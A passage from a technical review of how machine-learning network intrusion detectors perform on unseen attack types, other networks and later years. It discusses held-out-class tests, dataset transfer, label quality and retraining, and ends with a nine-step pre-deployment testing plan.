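### Why high confidence doesn't mean that a flow is familiar

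A neural network that sorts flows into K classes computes a raw score z for each class. It usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 across the trained classes, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Suppose the classes are benign, flood and port scan, and a flow gets raw scores of 8, 2 and 1. Its probability of being benign is 0.997. Raw scores of −2, −8 and −9 give the same probability, because only the differences between scores count. The negative scores might mean that the flow fits none of the classes, but softmax discards that information. A flow can therefore get a high probability for a class it fits poorly, if it fits the other classes much worse.

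Decision trees have a similar weakness. A tree that tests whether a flow lasted more than two seconds sends a three-second flow and a three-hour flow down the same branch, even if no training flow lasted longer than a minute.

*FLINT* (2026) tested a classifier that uses 5G radio signals to identify which type of neural network a group of devices is training. Its macro F1 on known types was 0.909, but a confidence threshold rejected only 11% of observations from unknown types. In image recognition, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that classifiers confidently accept unknown images that are close to a known class, and that a stronger image model can make this worse.

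Having only two classes, attack and benign, can help a detector with unseen attacks, because it only needs the flow to happen to fall on the attack side of its boundary. A classifier with a separate class for each attack can't name a new attack correctly, although it may still raise an alarm by labeling it as a known attack.

### Leaving out one class at a time

How new an attack is depends on what the training data contains. For a detector trained on web floods from the tool Hulk, a similar flood from another program comes from a new tool, and a Hulk flood with a lower request rate is a new variant. A port scan is a new attack type, because it looks for open services instead of overloading one.

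Papers differ in what they count as absent from training. *Jev-IDS* (2026) calls an attack in NSL-KDD novel if its name doesn't appear in the training records. By this definition, 300 of the 1,126 attack flows in its test sample are novel, but each of the 300 still belongs to one of four broad families, such as denial of service. Holding out campaigns tests detectors on known attack types, although some of the days that Campos held out also included unfamiliar tools.

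Leave-one-class-out testing measures how well a detector finds new types:

1. Group the attacks into families, and remove every flow of one family from the training data.
2. Train the model on benign traffic and the remaining families.
3. Set the threshold on separate benign traffic, for example at a false positive rate of 1%.
4. Measure recall on the missing family.
5. Put that family back, remove the next one and train a new model. Repeat the whole procedure with several random samples.

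*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* did this on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 with five random samples. The table shows mean recall at a false positive rate of about 1%. The convolutional network and the transformer are neural networks. The autoencoder was trained only on benign flows.

| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Autoencoder |
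|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 4.6% |

All four supervised models detected at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data. If attacks make up 20% of traffic and the false positive rate is 1%, a detector with perfect recall has an F1 of 0.98. XGBoost's mean recall of 40.2% on families absent from training would lower that to 0.56.

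DDoS was the easiest family to detect when held out of training, probably because the training data still contained similar DoS floods. For these models, DDoS was closer to a new tool than a new type of attack. But the neural networks missed nearly all DoS flows when DoS was held out and DDoS stayed in training, perhaps partly because the DoS family includes slow attacks as well as floods.

Recall on a new family also depends on which flows are in the training sample. The random forest caught over 80% of port scans with two of the five samples and about a quarter with the other three. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows with one sample and none with the other four. The botnet and web attack rows are the least reliable because they have only 221 and 32 test flows per sample.

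The area under the ROC curve hides many of these misses. XGBoost had an area of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only about 10% of them at the 1% threshold, because it ranked most of the scans above most benign traffic but below the highest-scoring 1%.

On the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the tree models had higher mean recall on unseen families, at 83.3% for the random forest and 71.0% for XGBoost. The convolutional network stayed at 28.5%. Port scans remained difficult for all three to detect.

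### Altered attacks are not new attacks

Some researchers test how detectors handle new attacks by altering known ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* began as such a test and added attack families absent from training only as a check. It altered up to 42 of the 82 features, choosing those an attacker can influence, such as packet sizes and timing. The changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature's value. Even the most effective alterations left recall between 90.9% and 99.7%, 24 to 72 percentage points above the same models' mean recall on unseen families.

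The random forest and XGBoost both detected 99.7% of the altered flows, but one caught 76% of unseen attacks and the other 40%. A detector's recall on variants is therefore a poor predictor of its recall on new attack types. Most of the altered records could not occur in real traffic, for instance because the byte rate no longer matched the bytes and duration. Recalculating those dependent features after each change barely changed the gap.

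### A reported collapse on unseen classes

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, a June 2026 preprint, reports a far larger drop. A random forest that sorted flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 into 15 classes had a macro F1 of 0.807 under a random split, but 0.021 when trained on the earliest 60% of flows and tested on the rest. The preprint attributes the drop to seven attack classes that appeared in the later flows but not in the training data.

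Macro F1 exaggerates the fall because a 15-class model can't output a class it never trained on. Each unseen class gets an F1 of zero, even if the model flags all of that class's flows as some other attack. If the later part contains only benign traffic and the seven unseen classes, the model's macro F1 can't exceed 1/8, or 0.125.

The preprint does not report recall for attacks versus benign traffic, but its other figures imply that the forest missed most attacks. Only the benign class scored above zero, so a macro F1 of 0.021 over at most 15 classes means that the benign F1 was at most about 0.32. Because the forest correctly passed 99.9% of benign flows, its benign F1 could be that low only if about four in five of the flows it labelled benign were attacks. Together with the weighted F1 of 0.051, this implies that the forest missed at least 80% of attack flows.

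That is much worse than the 83.3% mean recall in the leave-one-class-out test on the corrected version of the same dataset. The preprint removed seven classes at once instead of one family. Its forest raised false alarms on only 0.11% of benign flows, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

The preprint's control experiment used the earliest 60% of each class for training and the latest 40% for testing. The preprint reports a macro F1 of 0.787 and presents this as evidence that missing classes matter more than the passage of time. But this kind of split can put parts of one campaign in both the training and test sets, so the control can't separate the effect of an unseen class from that of an unseen campaign.

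The data also has problems. The preprint lists SSH password guessing among the attacks after the cut, although the dataset's timetable puts it on the first day of recording. It also keeps only 875,951 of about 16 million flows, even though it reports that its limit of 200,000 flows per class removed none. Unseen classes are a plausible cause of the collapse, but the 0.78 drop in macro F1 is a poor estimate of their effect.

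### Training on one web flood and detecting another

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tanchun*, report much better results on unfamiliar DDoS attacks. Their detector handles attacks that overload a web server with requests or hold its connections open. Individual requests may look ordinary, so it examines each client's behaviour over time:

1. Group the flows between each client and server, and divide them into 15 one-second slots.
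2. Calculate 11 numbers for each slot, including the number of flows and the average bytes per flow.
3. During training, describe each sequence with seven attributes, such as how intense, persistent and regular the client's requests are, and rate each attribute low, medium or high.
4. Train a neural network to separate attacks from benign traffic while also placing sequences with the same attributes close together.

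Li and colleagues trained the network on one of four attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (the flood tools LOIC, HOIC and GoldenEye, and the slow attack Slowloris) and tested it on the others. Its F1 score averaged 0.955, compared with 0.871 for the same network without the attributes and 0.075 for NetBeacon, a tree-based classifier that judges single flows.

The next experiment used five real attacks, three HTTP floods and two HTTPS floods, which a DDoS filtering system had recorded. The benign traffic was 317,010 flows from a university's web servers. When a detector was trained on one attack and tested on another, F1 was close to or above 0.90 for most pairs.

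These results are consistent with the failures on port scans and password guessing. All five real attacks flood a web server with requests, so for a detector trained on one, the others are new tools or variants rather than new kinds of attack. Slowloris differs more from the floods, but it also ties up a web server with persistent, automated connections. The experiment is good evidence that patterns of behaviour over time can generalise between web attacks, even where features of single flows don't.

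The attacks and the benign flows in the real-traffic test come from different networks, so a detector could succeed on every pair of attacks by learning how the networks differ rather than how attacks differ from benign traffic. Li and colleagues limit this risk by using only start times, durations, and packet and byte counts, but packet counts and timing can still reflect the network. Benign traffic recorded on the attacked networks would help settle the question, but none was available because the filtering system kept only suspicious traffic.

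### A sudden crowd of legitimate visitors

Unseen benign traffic causes false alarms. When concert tickets go on sale, thousands of people may open the same page within a minute. The server receives requests from many new addresses, and as it slows down, connections time out and browsers try again. A DDoS attack can produce all of these signs. If the training data contains only low-volume benign traffic and flood attacks, a classifier can learn that heavy traffic means an attack. A detector trained only on normal traffic may flag the surge because it is unusual.

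Suppose a detector examines a million ordinary benign flows an hour and wrongly flags 1% of them, raising 10,000 false alarms. A ticket sale then adds 500,000 benign flows an hour, and the detector flags 60% of those. It now raises 310,000 false alarms an hour, and its false positive rate is 20.7%. If an automatic system blocks the flagged addresses, it denies service to customers, as a DDoS attack would.

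A leave-one-class-out test on attacks can't show whether a detector mistakes a flash crowd of legitimate users for an attack, because recall counts only attack flows. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar could have perfect recall on every new attack and still flag the whole crowd. Measuring the false positive rate doesn't help either if the benign test traffic contains no flash crowd.

Engineers can run the same test on benign traffic. They remove one activity from training, such as backups, software updates or a busy sale, and measure the false positive rate on that activity alone. Most benchmarks give all benign traffic a single label, so engineers first have to divide it by activity. The groups that Wilkinson and Thomson found by clustering could roughly substitute for named activities.

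Tanchun's attributes might help with crowds, since each visitor still pauses to read and opens different pages, while a bot tends to repeat itself. Li and colleagues tested Tanchun on changed benign traffic, though not on a crowd. They trained it on traffic recorded at one point on a network on 1 January 2024, with attacks added, and tested it on traffic from the same point a week later. Tanchun had an F1 of 0.982, while four detectors that look for anomalies without learning from attacks scored between 0.27 and 0.33.

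One of those four, NetVigil, had an accuracy of 0.171 and an F1 of 0.271. If both figures come from the same test, benign flows that it correctly passed made up only about 2% of all flows. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to the detectors mistaking changed benign traffic for anomalies.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding new things. Most of its successes in other fields involve finding similar things. For example, a shop's recommendation system looks for products like those a customer has bought, and a spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail.

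A normal-only detector is trained only on normal traffic. Treating everything else as an attack is justified only if the training data covers all normal behaviour, which is called the closed-world assumption. This assumption is hard to satisfy because network traffic varies so much, especially over short periods. Errors also do more harm than in other uses of machine learning. A bad recommendation does a shop little harm, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm.

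Sommer and Paxson suggested that machine learning for intrusion detection may suit variations of known attacks better than unknown ones, and they advised researchers to aim at narrow, well-understood threats. Tanchun's results fit that advice, as does the finding that all four supervised models easily detected unseen DDoS traffic.

Similarity to other families explains the random forest's 76% mean recall on unseen families less well, since botnet traffic has no obvious relative among them. One possible explanation is that the trees split their votes on unfamiliar flows. If nearly all trees vote benign on ordinary traffic, the 1% threshold may require only a few attack votes, and a split vote alone could trigger an alarm. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

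### Detectors that look for the unfamiliar

Normal-only detectors are trained only on normal traffic, so new types of attack should be no harder for them to detect than old ones. But they raise many false alarms or miss many attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, the autoencoder in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* detected 4.6% of attack flows on average, and an isolation forest detected 10.5%.

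In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off by calculating the false positive rate at which each detector catches 95% of an attack class. They used LYCOS-IDS2017 and kept Heartbleed and SQL injection out of training.

| Detector | Known attacks, mean | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural classifier | 0.10% | 99.4% | 0.55% |
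| Autoencoder | 20.5% | 2.3% | 34.7% |
| Isolation forest | 58.6% | 11.0% | 65.8% |
| CLAD | 0.02% | 0.73% | 0.33% |

The ordinary classifier handled SQL injection well, probably because other web attacks remained in the training data. It failed completely on Heartbleed, which does not closely resemble any other attack in the data.

Wilkie and colleagues' method, CLAD, uses known attacks to learn a tighter description of benign traffic. A neural network maps each flow to a direction in a vector space. Training pulls benign flows towards one direction and pushes known attacks towards the opposite one. The score for a new flow depends only on its angle from the benign direction, so a new attack doesn't have to resemble an old one to be detected.

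CLAD's mean false positive rate on the two unseen attacks was 0.53%, compared with 18.5% for the autoencoder. On a link with 29 million benign flows a day, those rates would produce about 154,000 and 5.4 million false alarms. The evidence is also limited, because Heartbleed has only 11 flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 and SQL injection has 21 in the original. A few difficult flows can therefore determine the result.

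A separate analysis by Wilkie and colleagues suggests that the margin between benign traffic and unseen attacks is narrow. They measured distance from the benign centre on a scale from 0 to 2. Benign flows averaged 0.004, known attacks 1.92 and two held-out attack classes 0.043. The unseen attacks were much closer to benign traffic than to known attacks. New benign traffic might fall in the same region, but the test included no unseen benign class.

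### Detectors that can answer "unknown"

A classifier with a reject option can return "unknown" instead of choosing a class. The simplest version rejects a flow when the highest softmax probability is low. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested this with tree models that had a separate class for each attack family. At a 1% false positive rate, the random forest's mean recall on unseen families was 67.0%, compared with 76.2% for its two-class version. XGBoost's was 52.7%, compared with 40.2% for its two-class version. The reject rule itself did not improve recall, since flagging every flow with a low benign probability gave the same recall in every case.

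Rejecting flows by their distance from known classes works better than rejecting them by softmax confidence. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, a classifier of encrypted traffic measured the distance from each flow to the nearest class centre. With the threshold set to accept 95% of traffic from known applications, it wrongly accepted 34% of traffic from unknown ones, compared with 61% for softmax confidence. Removing the training objectives meant to shape those distances reduced the 34% to 25%. The models that separated known classes most clearly tended to be worse at rejecting unknown ones, so improving a detector's performance on familiar traffic may make it worse at recognising unfamiliar traffic.

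That threshold also rejects 5% of familiar traffic. On a link with 29 million familiar flows a day, the detector would label 1.45 million of them "unknown" even if no new kind of traffic appeared.

Wilkie and colleagues extended CLAD to several classes by giving each known class its own centre. The extended version, CLOSR, separated unknown attacks from known classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.974, compared with 0.801 for the next best method, an autoencoder combined with a classifier. CLOSR was slightly worse at classifying known traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.53%, compared with 0.07% for the most accurate classifier in the comparison.

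Unknown traffic can also be harmless. Flows from a ticket sale and a new botnet may both be far from every known class, so an operator who treats all unknown flows as attacks will block customers too. Sending unknown flows to an analyst avoids this but takes time. Once the analyst has labelled a few examples, engineers can add the new class with a method such as Zhao and colleagues', but catching the first occurrence of an attack still depends on the detector flagging traffic it has no examples of.

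## Does a detector keep its score on another network or in a later year?

On another network, or after years in use, a detector has to classify attacks and benign traffic that both differ from its training data. Its score usually falls, sometimes almost to zero, but some of the reported drops have other causes.

### Three changes that arrive together

The features of traffic may change between networks or over time. A nightly backup that takes two minutes over a slow link takes ten seconds over a fast one, which changes its duration and packet rate. The share of attacks in the traffic and the definition of an attack may also change. One company bans remote-access tools that another gives its support staff, and datasets differ on whether failed login attempts count as attacks.

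A change in the share of attacks affects F1 only through the prevalence π, while a change in the features alters recall and the false positive rate. A change in the definition of an attack relabels some flows, so a detector's score changes even if it raises exactly the same alarms.

These changes usually happen together. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift, the change of traffic over time, as permanent and as affecting attacks and background traffic at the same time.

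### Matching features and labels

A transfer test trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another without retraining. The result means little unless both datasets define their features the same way. In *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*, Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen used NSL-KDD and gureKDD, which follows the KDD Cup 99 design but comes from a different network. A random forest trained on gureKDD had an F1 of 0.04 on NSL-KDD.

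They traced the failure to the feature that names the service. Web traffic was always "http" in gureKDD, but NSL-KDD had four names for it, depending on the port. After they renamed the services to match, F1 rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the number of trees, so the mismatched names had caused nearly all of the apparent failure to transfer.

The safest remedy is to rebuild both datasets from their packets with the same software. The other option is to keep only the features that both datasets share, which can leave very few. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found only seven in common between UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. Its random forest performed much worse when trained on either dataset and tested on the other, and the paper attributes part of the drop to the lost features. A fairer baseline for the cross-dataset score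 would be the within-dataset score with the same seven features.

The attack labels also have to match. UNSW-NB15 has exploits, worms and reconnaissance, while CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has mostly floods, botnets and password guessing. Only denial of service appears in both, and the match is loose. Researchers can still test whether a model separates attacks from benign traffic, but this tests it on unseen attack types as well as an unseen network.

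### From CIC-IDS2017 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and back

These two datasets are a better match. They come from the same institute and share most of their features and attack tools, but the networks differ. Campos trained a random forest, XGBoost and AdaBoost (an older relative of XGBoost) on each dataset and tested them on the other. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from his balanced accuracies. The last column shows F1 recalculated as if the test set had the other dataset's share of attacks.

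| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 with the other share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 10.9% | 0.776 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% | 0.381 | 0.38 |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7.1% | 0.517 | 0.44 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 8.5% | 0.459 | 0.55 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 20.9% | 0.274 | 0.41 |
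| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32.1% | 0.430 | 0.68 |

All three models score higher when trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data than the other way round, but the two test sets contain different shares of attacks. Campos cut the benign traffic of 2018 from about 13.5 million flows to 2 million, so attacks make up 58% of that test set and 20% of the 2017 one. XGBoost and AdaBoost would score higher when trained on 2018 if both test sets had 58% attacks, and higher when trained on 2017 if both had 20%, though AdaBoost only slightly. Only the random forest would score higher when trained on 2017 at either share, so the results don't establish that CIC-IDS2017 is the better training set.

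When the models sort attacks by type, training on the 2018 data gives the higher F1 instead. XGBoost averages 0.813 when trained on 2018 and tested on 2017, but 0.392 when the years are swapped. Even with the higher F1, its balanced accuracy is only 0.286. Benign traffic is 80% of the 2017 data, so labelling every flow benign would give a size-weighted F1 of about 0.72.

A detector can do worse on a new attack campaign than on a new network. When whole campaigns of CIC-IDS2017 were held out of training, the random forest's recall on them was 38.2% in its best run, compared with 68.3% on the 2018 network. XGBoost's recall was instead higher on the held-out campaigns (47.4%) than on the 2018 network (23.5%). The forest may have done better on the 2018 network because the 2018 attacks reuse tools from 2017, whereas some held-out campaigns used a tool that was missing from the training data.

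### Which attacks transfer

D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test on the same two datasets in *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection*. They trained twelve kinds of supervised model on CIC-IDS2017, varying the amount of training data and removing up to 20 of the most useful features, then tested them unchanged on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

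Models trained on all attacks together did poorly. The best of them had a recall of 90% or more, but only 50% to 60% of their alarms were correct. One tree-based method trained on 0.1% of the 2017 data reached an F1 above 98.5% on the rest but scored close to zero on the 2018 data.

Models trained on a single class of attack did better when the attack was a flood. For DoS attacks on web servers, logistic regression had a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 70% to 75%. On one of the two DDoS days, a support vector machine with a curved boundary was almost perfect. But tree models that had found 90% to 100% of web attacks such as SQL injection within CIC-IDS2017 mostly found fewer than 40% in the newer data.

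The DDoS results are the best evidence that some detectors do transfer, and they agree with what Li and colleagues found for web floods. But they are the best of a very large number of runs. Results changed erratically with the scaling of the features and the amount of training data, and many of the best models had used 1% of the data or less. D'hooge and colleagues could pick the best models because they had the 2018 labels, whereas an operator on a new network has no labels.

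Shortcuts caused some of the failures. On one day of DoS traffic, a tree-based model did no better than chance until the team removed its five most useful features, including the timestamp. Recall then rose to 72.4% and precision to 99.5%.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* uses the same features for both datasets and equal numbers of attack and benign flows throughout. XGBoost had an F1 of 0.81 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but 0.07 with the datasets swapped, when it caught 3.9% of attacks. The share of attacks can't explain that difference, because it was the same in both tests. The paper suggests that a model trained mainly on floods learns to identify attacks by high volume and so misses the quieter attacks in UNSW-NB15. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't record recall for each type of attack, which would have tested it.

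The choice of features may also have contributed. Removing the TTL and packet-length features left F1 at 0.03 in the first direction. Removing three more features raised it to 0.81, while the score within UNSW-NB15 stayed at 0.997. The study chose its final feature set using this transfer score, so 0.81 is probably optimistic. It did not use the score in the other direction to choose features.

The same study tested RoBERTa, a language model that reads each flow as a line of text. On the 2018 data, it flagged 78% of benign flows, and its F1 of 0.66 was slightly below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every flow.

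Small models for industrial equipment did even worse. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on one dataset of connected industrial devices. All four had an F1 of about 0.97 on that dataset, but between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second, Gotham, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third, WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The decision tree relied most on whether a record had no destination port, which was true of 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but less than 0.5% in the other two datasets. The third dataset also lacked four of the 16 features, which the researchers filled with zeros.

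Which of the two new datasets is harder for the decision tree depends on the mix of attack and normal traffic. In test sets that the paper calls balanced, the tree scored 0.53 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 and 0.17 on Gotham. With the natural mix, it scored 0.13 and 0.18. Its recall barely changed. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks fell from about 37% to 7% of the test set on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 but stayed near 10% on Gotham.

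### Four detectors on five datasets

In *Expectations Versus Reality*, Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran four published detectors in their standard configurations on data the detectors' makers didn't choose. Kitsune and HELAD use autoencoders to look for departures from normal traffic, the third is a supervised neural network, and Slips is an open-source program that analyses behaviour. The table shows their F1 scores. The last three datasets contain traffic from connected devices.

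| Dataset | Kitsune | HELAD | Neural network | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Stratosphere IoT | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Mirai | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The neural network that Hesford and colleagues call the most versatile has a recall of exactly 1 on every dataset, and its accuracy always equals its precision. This happens when a detector flags everything. The network's F1 is lowest on Stratosphere because attacks made up only 21% of that test data, compared with at least 90% of the others.

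The comparison between detectors has the same weakness. Judging from the published scores on CIC-IDS2017, attacks made up about 0.5% of the data given to Kitsune, 55% of HELAD's and 98% of the neural network's. With the same error rates, Kitsune would have had an F1 of 0.84 instead of 0.02 on HELAD's mix, even though it flagged about 45% of benign traffic. Kitsune and HELAD also need a period of normal traffic to learn from, and some of the datasets don't include one. The study is good evidence that off-the-shelf detectors give unpredictable results, but it doesn't reliably show which of them is best.

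### Ten years on one link

To measure change over time, researchers need traffic recordings from the same place years apart. In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) used a public archive of daily 15-minute recordings from a link between Japan and the United States. They drew about three million flows from January of 2011, 2016 and 2021, and computed the same kind of features as in CIC-IDS2017.

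Five models were compared within each year, but only two across years. A random forest trained and tested on 2021 traffic had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. When trained on 2011 traffic instead, it scored 0.61 on the 2021 flows. A neural network that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the traffic, so a change in that share can't explain either fall.

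The drop in score doesn't grow steadily with the age of the training data. A second forest, apparently the one trained on 2016 traffic, scored 0.55, lower than the forest trained on traffic five years older.

Nobody knows for certain which flows in these recordings are attacks. The labels come from MAWILab, an automatic process:

1. Four detectors that need no labels, each with three settings, raise alarms on the traffic.
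2. The software groups alarms that cover the same flows. For two alarms with flow sets A and B, the overlap is |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).
3. A statistical method accepts or rejects each group. Accepted groups become "anomalous", and rejected ones become "suspicious" or "notice".
4. Traffic without an alarm counts as benign.

Schraven and colleagues treat all three alarm labels as attacks, including alarms that the third step rejected. Their published scores imply that 56% to 74% of flows carry an attack label, depending on the year. In UGR'16, known unwanted traffic made up about 2.4% of the data. Flagging every flow in the 2021 sample as an attack would give an F1 of 0.85, while the forest trained on that year scored 0.89.

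The experiment therefore measures how well a model reproduces the alarms of other detectors. Those detectors respond to whatever is unusual in a recording, so what counts as an attack may have changed over the decade along with the traffic. The starting score of 0.90 may also be too high, because when a single month is split, flows from one anomaly can end up in both the training and test sets. Training on early January 2021 and testing on late January would show how much of the drop comes from age. Li and colleagues' detector still worked well after a week, so age may matter little over short intervals, though their test used different attacks and labels.

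### Public datasets and live networks

In *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) question whether years of rising benchmark scores amount to progress. They write that researchers typically propose a detector, train and test it on a public dataset, and report almost perfect detection. They call it "just a hope" that such results will carry over to working networks.

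They give several reasons. Test networks simplify topology, speed and workload. Earlier work by the same group found that the DoS attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and several other public recordings barely affect a well-configured web server, so a detector can score 100% on attacks that do little damage. Many papers omit the false positive rate. Tuning a deep network for one dataset can take weeks or months, and papers seldom report how long retuning it for another would take.

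The critique is a position paper with few measurements of its own. The transfer experiments support most of its claims, though the results for floods are a partial exception. Catillo and colleagues would keep public datasets but ask their makers to vary the timing and settings of attacks and to record how the attacks degrade the victim's performance. They also ask detector builders to test on other datasets or, preferably, on real traffic.

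Tests on live traffic are rare, partly because recall is hard to measure there. Analysts can calculate precision by checking each alarm, but to calculate recall they also need to know about the attacks that raised no alarm. Incident reports don't provide a full list of those attacks. At the security operations centre described in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), which monitors between one and ten million connections a day, staff don't report most unsuccessful attacks as incidents.

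Staging attacks on a live network avoids this problem. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) trained two classifiers in the same way, one on data descended from KDD Cup 99 and one on a more modern dataset, then ran both on live traffic during staged scans. The test covers only reconnaissance, and its periods of normal traffic lasted 30 to 60 seconds, far too short to estimate daily false alarms.

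Other recent work uses real traffic but tests graph-based detectors, which model the connections between machines. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) examines them on data from a large company and in a production environment. Zhao and Hassan's campus recordings also involved graph-based detectors. These studies do not show what F1 a benchmark-trained flow classifier would reach over weeks of live traffic.

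### Retraining on local traffic

Instead of deploying a model trained in someone else's test network, an operator can use the benchmark to choose a method and then train it on local traffic. This is a reasonable way to handle differences in features, since the new model learns from the machines and users it will protect. However, the operator may not have enough labels for that traffic.

Hakim and colleagues measured how much retraining on a few local labels improves detectors. They set aside half of a sample of Gotham records for retraining and tested on the other half. The decision tree didn't improve until it had 14,805 labelled records, when its F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The LSTM reached 0.59 with 2,961 records but fell back to 0.43 with 14,805. A simple feed-forward network barely improved, and a convolutional one didn't improve. No model came close to its original F1 of 0.97.

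Differences in the retraining methods may explain part of this. The tree was trained on the old and new data together, so even 14,805 local records were only about 7% of its training set. The neural networks continued training on the new records alone. Hakim and colleagues didn't report a model trained only on Gotham, which an operator with enough labels would probably try first.

About a tenth of the Gotham records are attacks, so 2,961 records include roughly 300 attack examples. On a network where one flow in 1,000 belongs to an attack, an analyst labelling flows at random would have to check about 300,000 to find 300 attack flows, and most of those might come from a single campaign. Staging attacks takes less work and gives reliable labels, but if one machine launches them all, the detector can again learn the kind of shortcuts found in test network data.

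Operators without attack labels can keep the model and reset its threshold on local benign traffic, which controls false alarms but can't restore lost recall. In the failed direction of the Three-Axis study, XGBoost caught 3.9% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign flows, so a different threshold would probably help little. Operators can also retrain a normal-only detector on recent traffic, but each retraining brings a new risk of contamination.

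Operators also have to decide when to retrain a detector. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. The first compares the distribution of new traffic with that of old traffic. It needs no labels, but it can't show whether detection has become worse. A new video service, for example, may change the traffic a great deal without affecting the detector. The second tracks the model's errors, which measures detection directly but requires a continuous supply of labels.

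A retrained model can learn to miss the same attacks as the old one if analysts check only the flows that raised an alarm and everything else enters the new training set as benign. Old data also needs pruning. Schraven and colleagues found that combining samples from neighbouring periods helped their neural network slightly, while combining all three years made it worse.

Rule-based detectors also need upkeep. The operations centre in *Ruling the Unruly* updates its rules daily. But a supplier can write a rule once and send it to every customer, whereas each operator has to produce its own local labels. Campos adds that frequent retraining has limited benefit if the data remains narrow. The benchmark score was also measured before retraining, so the operator needs a second set of local labels, kept out of training, to measure the retrained model's F1.

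## Which tests would expose the gap before deployment?

A detector can fail on a working network for several reasons, and no single test covers them all. Engineers can look for these failures in nine steps, starting with easy checks on the benchmark and ending with a trial on the live network.

### Nine steps in order

| Step | Failure it reveals | Data it needs | What a pass leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
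| 1. State the network and alarm budget | Features the network can't supply, or more alarms than staff can check | Daily flow counts, available features, staff time | How well the detector works |
| 2. Audit the labels | Scores that reward wrong answers | Packet captures for a random sample of flows | Whether the traffic is realistic |
| 3. Run a one-rule baseline | A test that is too easy | The benchmark alone | Shortcuts that combine several features |
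| 4. Hold out whole campaigns | Memory of near-copies | Campaign records, with at least two campaigns per attack type | Shortcuts that all the campaigns share |
| 5. Fix the threshold in advance | A score that depends on tuning with test attacks | Separate benign traffic | Later changes in benign traffic |
| 6. Add hidden attacks or wrong labels to the training data | Dependence on clean training data | A pool of attacks kept out of the test set | Errors with a different pattern |
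| 7. Hold out classes, both attack and benign | Misses and false alarms on unseen classes | Labels for attack families and benign activities | Kinds of traffic that nobody recorded |
| 8. Test on another network | Reliance on one network's machines and users | A second dataset with matching features and labels | The operator's own network |
| 9. Run silently on live traffic | False alarms on real users, and missed staged attacks | A live feed, staged attacks, analysts' time | Attacks that nobody staged, and later changes |

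Running the tests in this order saves work because an early failure can make later results meaningless. For example, wrong test labels distort every later score, and a threshold tuned on test attacks can hide the effect of contamination.

Step 1 can rule out a detector before anyone trains it. Husák, Manoj and Kumar, in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, warn against using every feature in a public dataset. For example, because of encryption, an operator would have to get KDD Cup 99's login counts from the target machine's logs and match them to the right flows.

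For step 3, Arp and colleagues give a good example of what a simple rule can reveal. They took a 119-minute recording of the Mirai botnet spreading through a small network and compared the autoencoder-based detector Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets:

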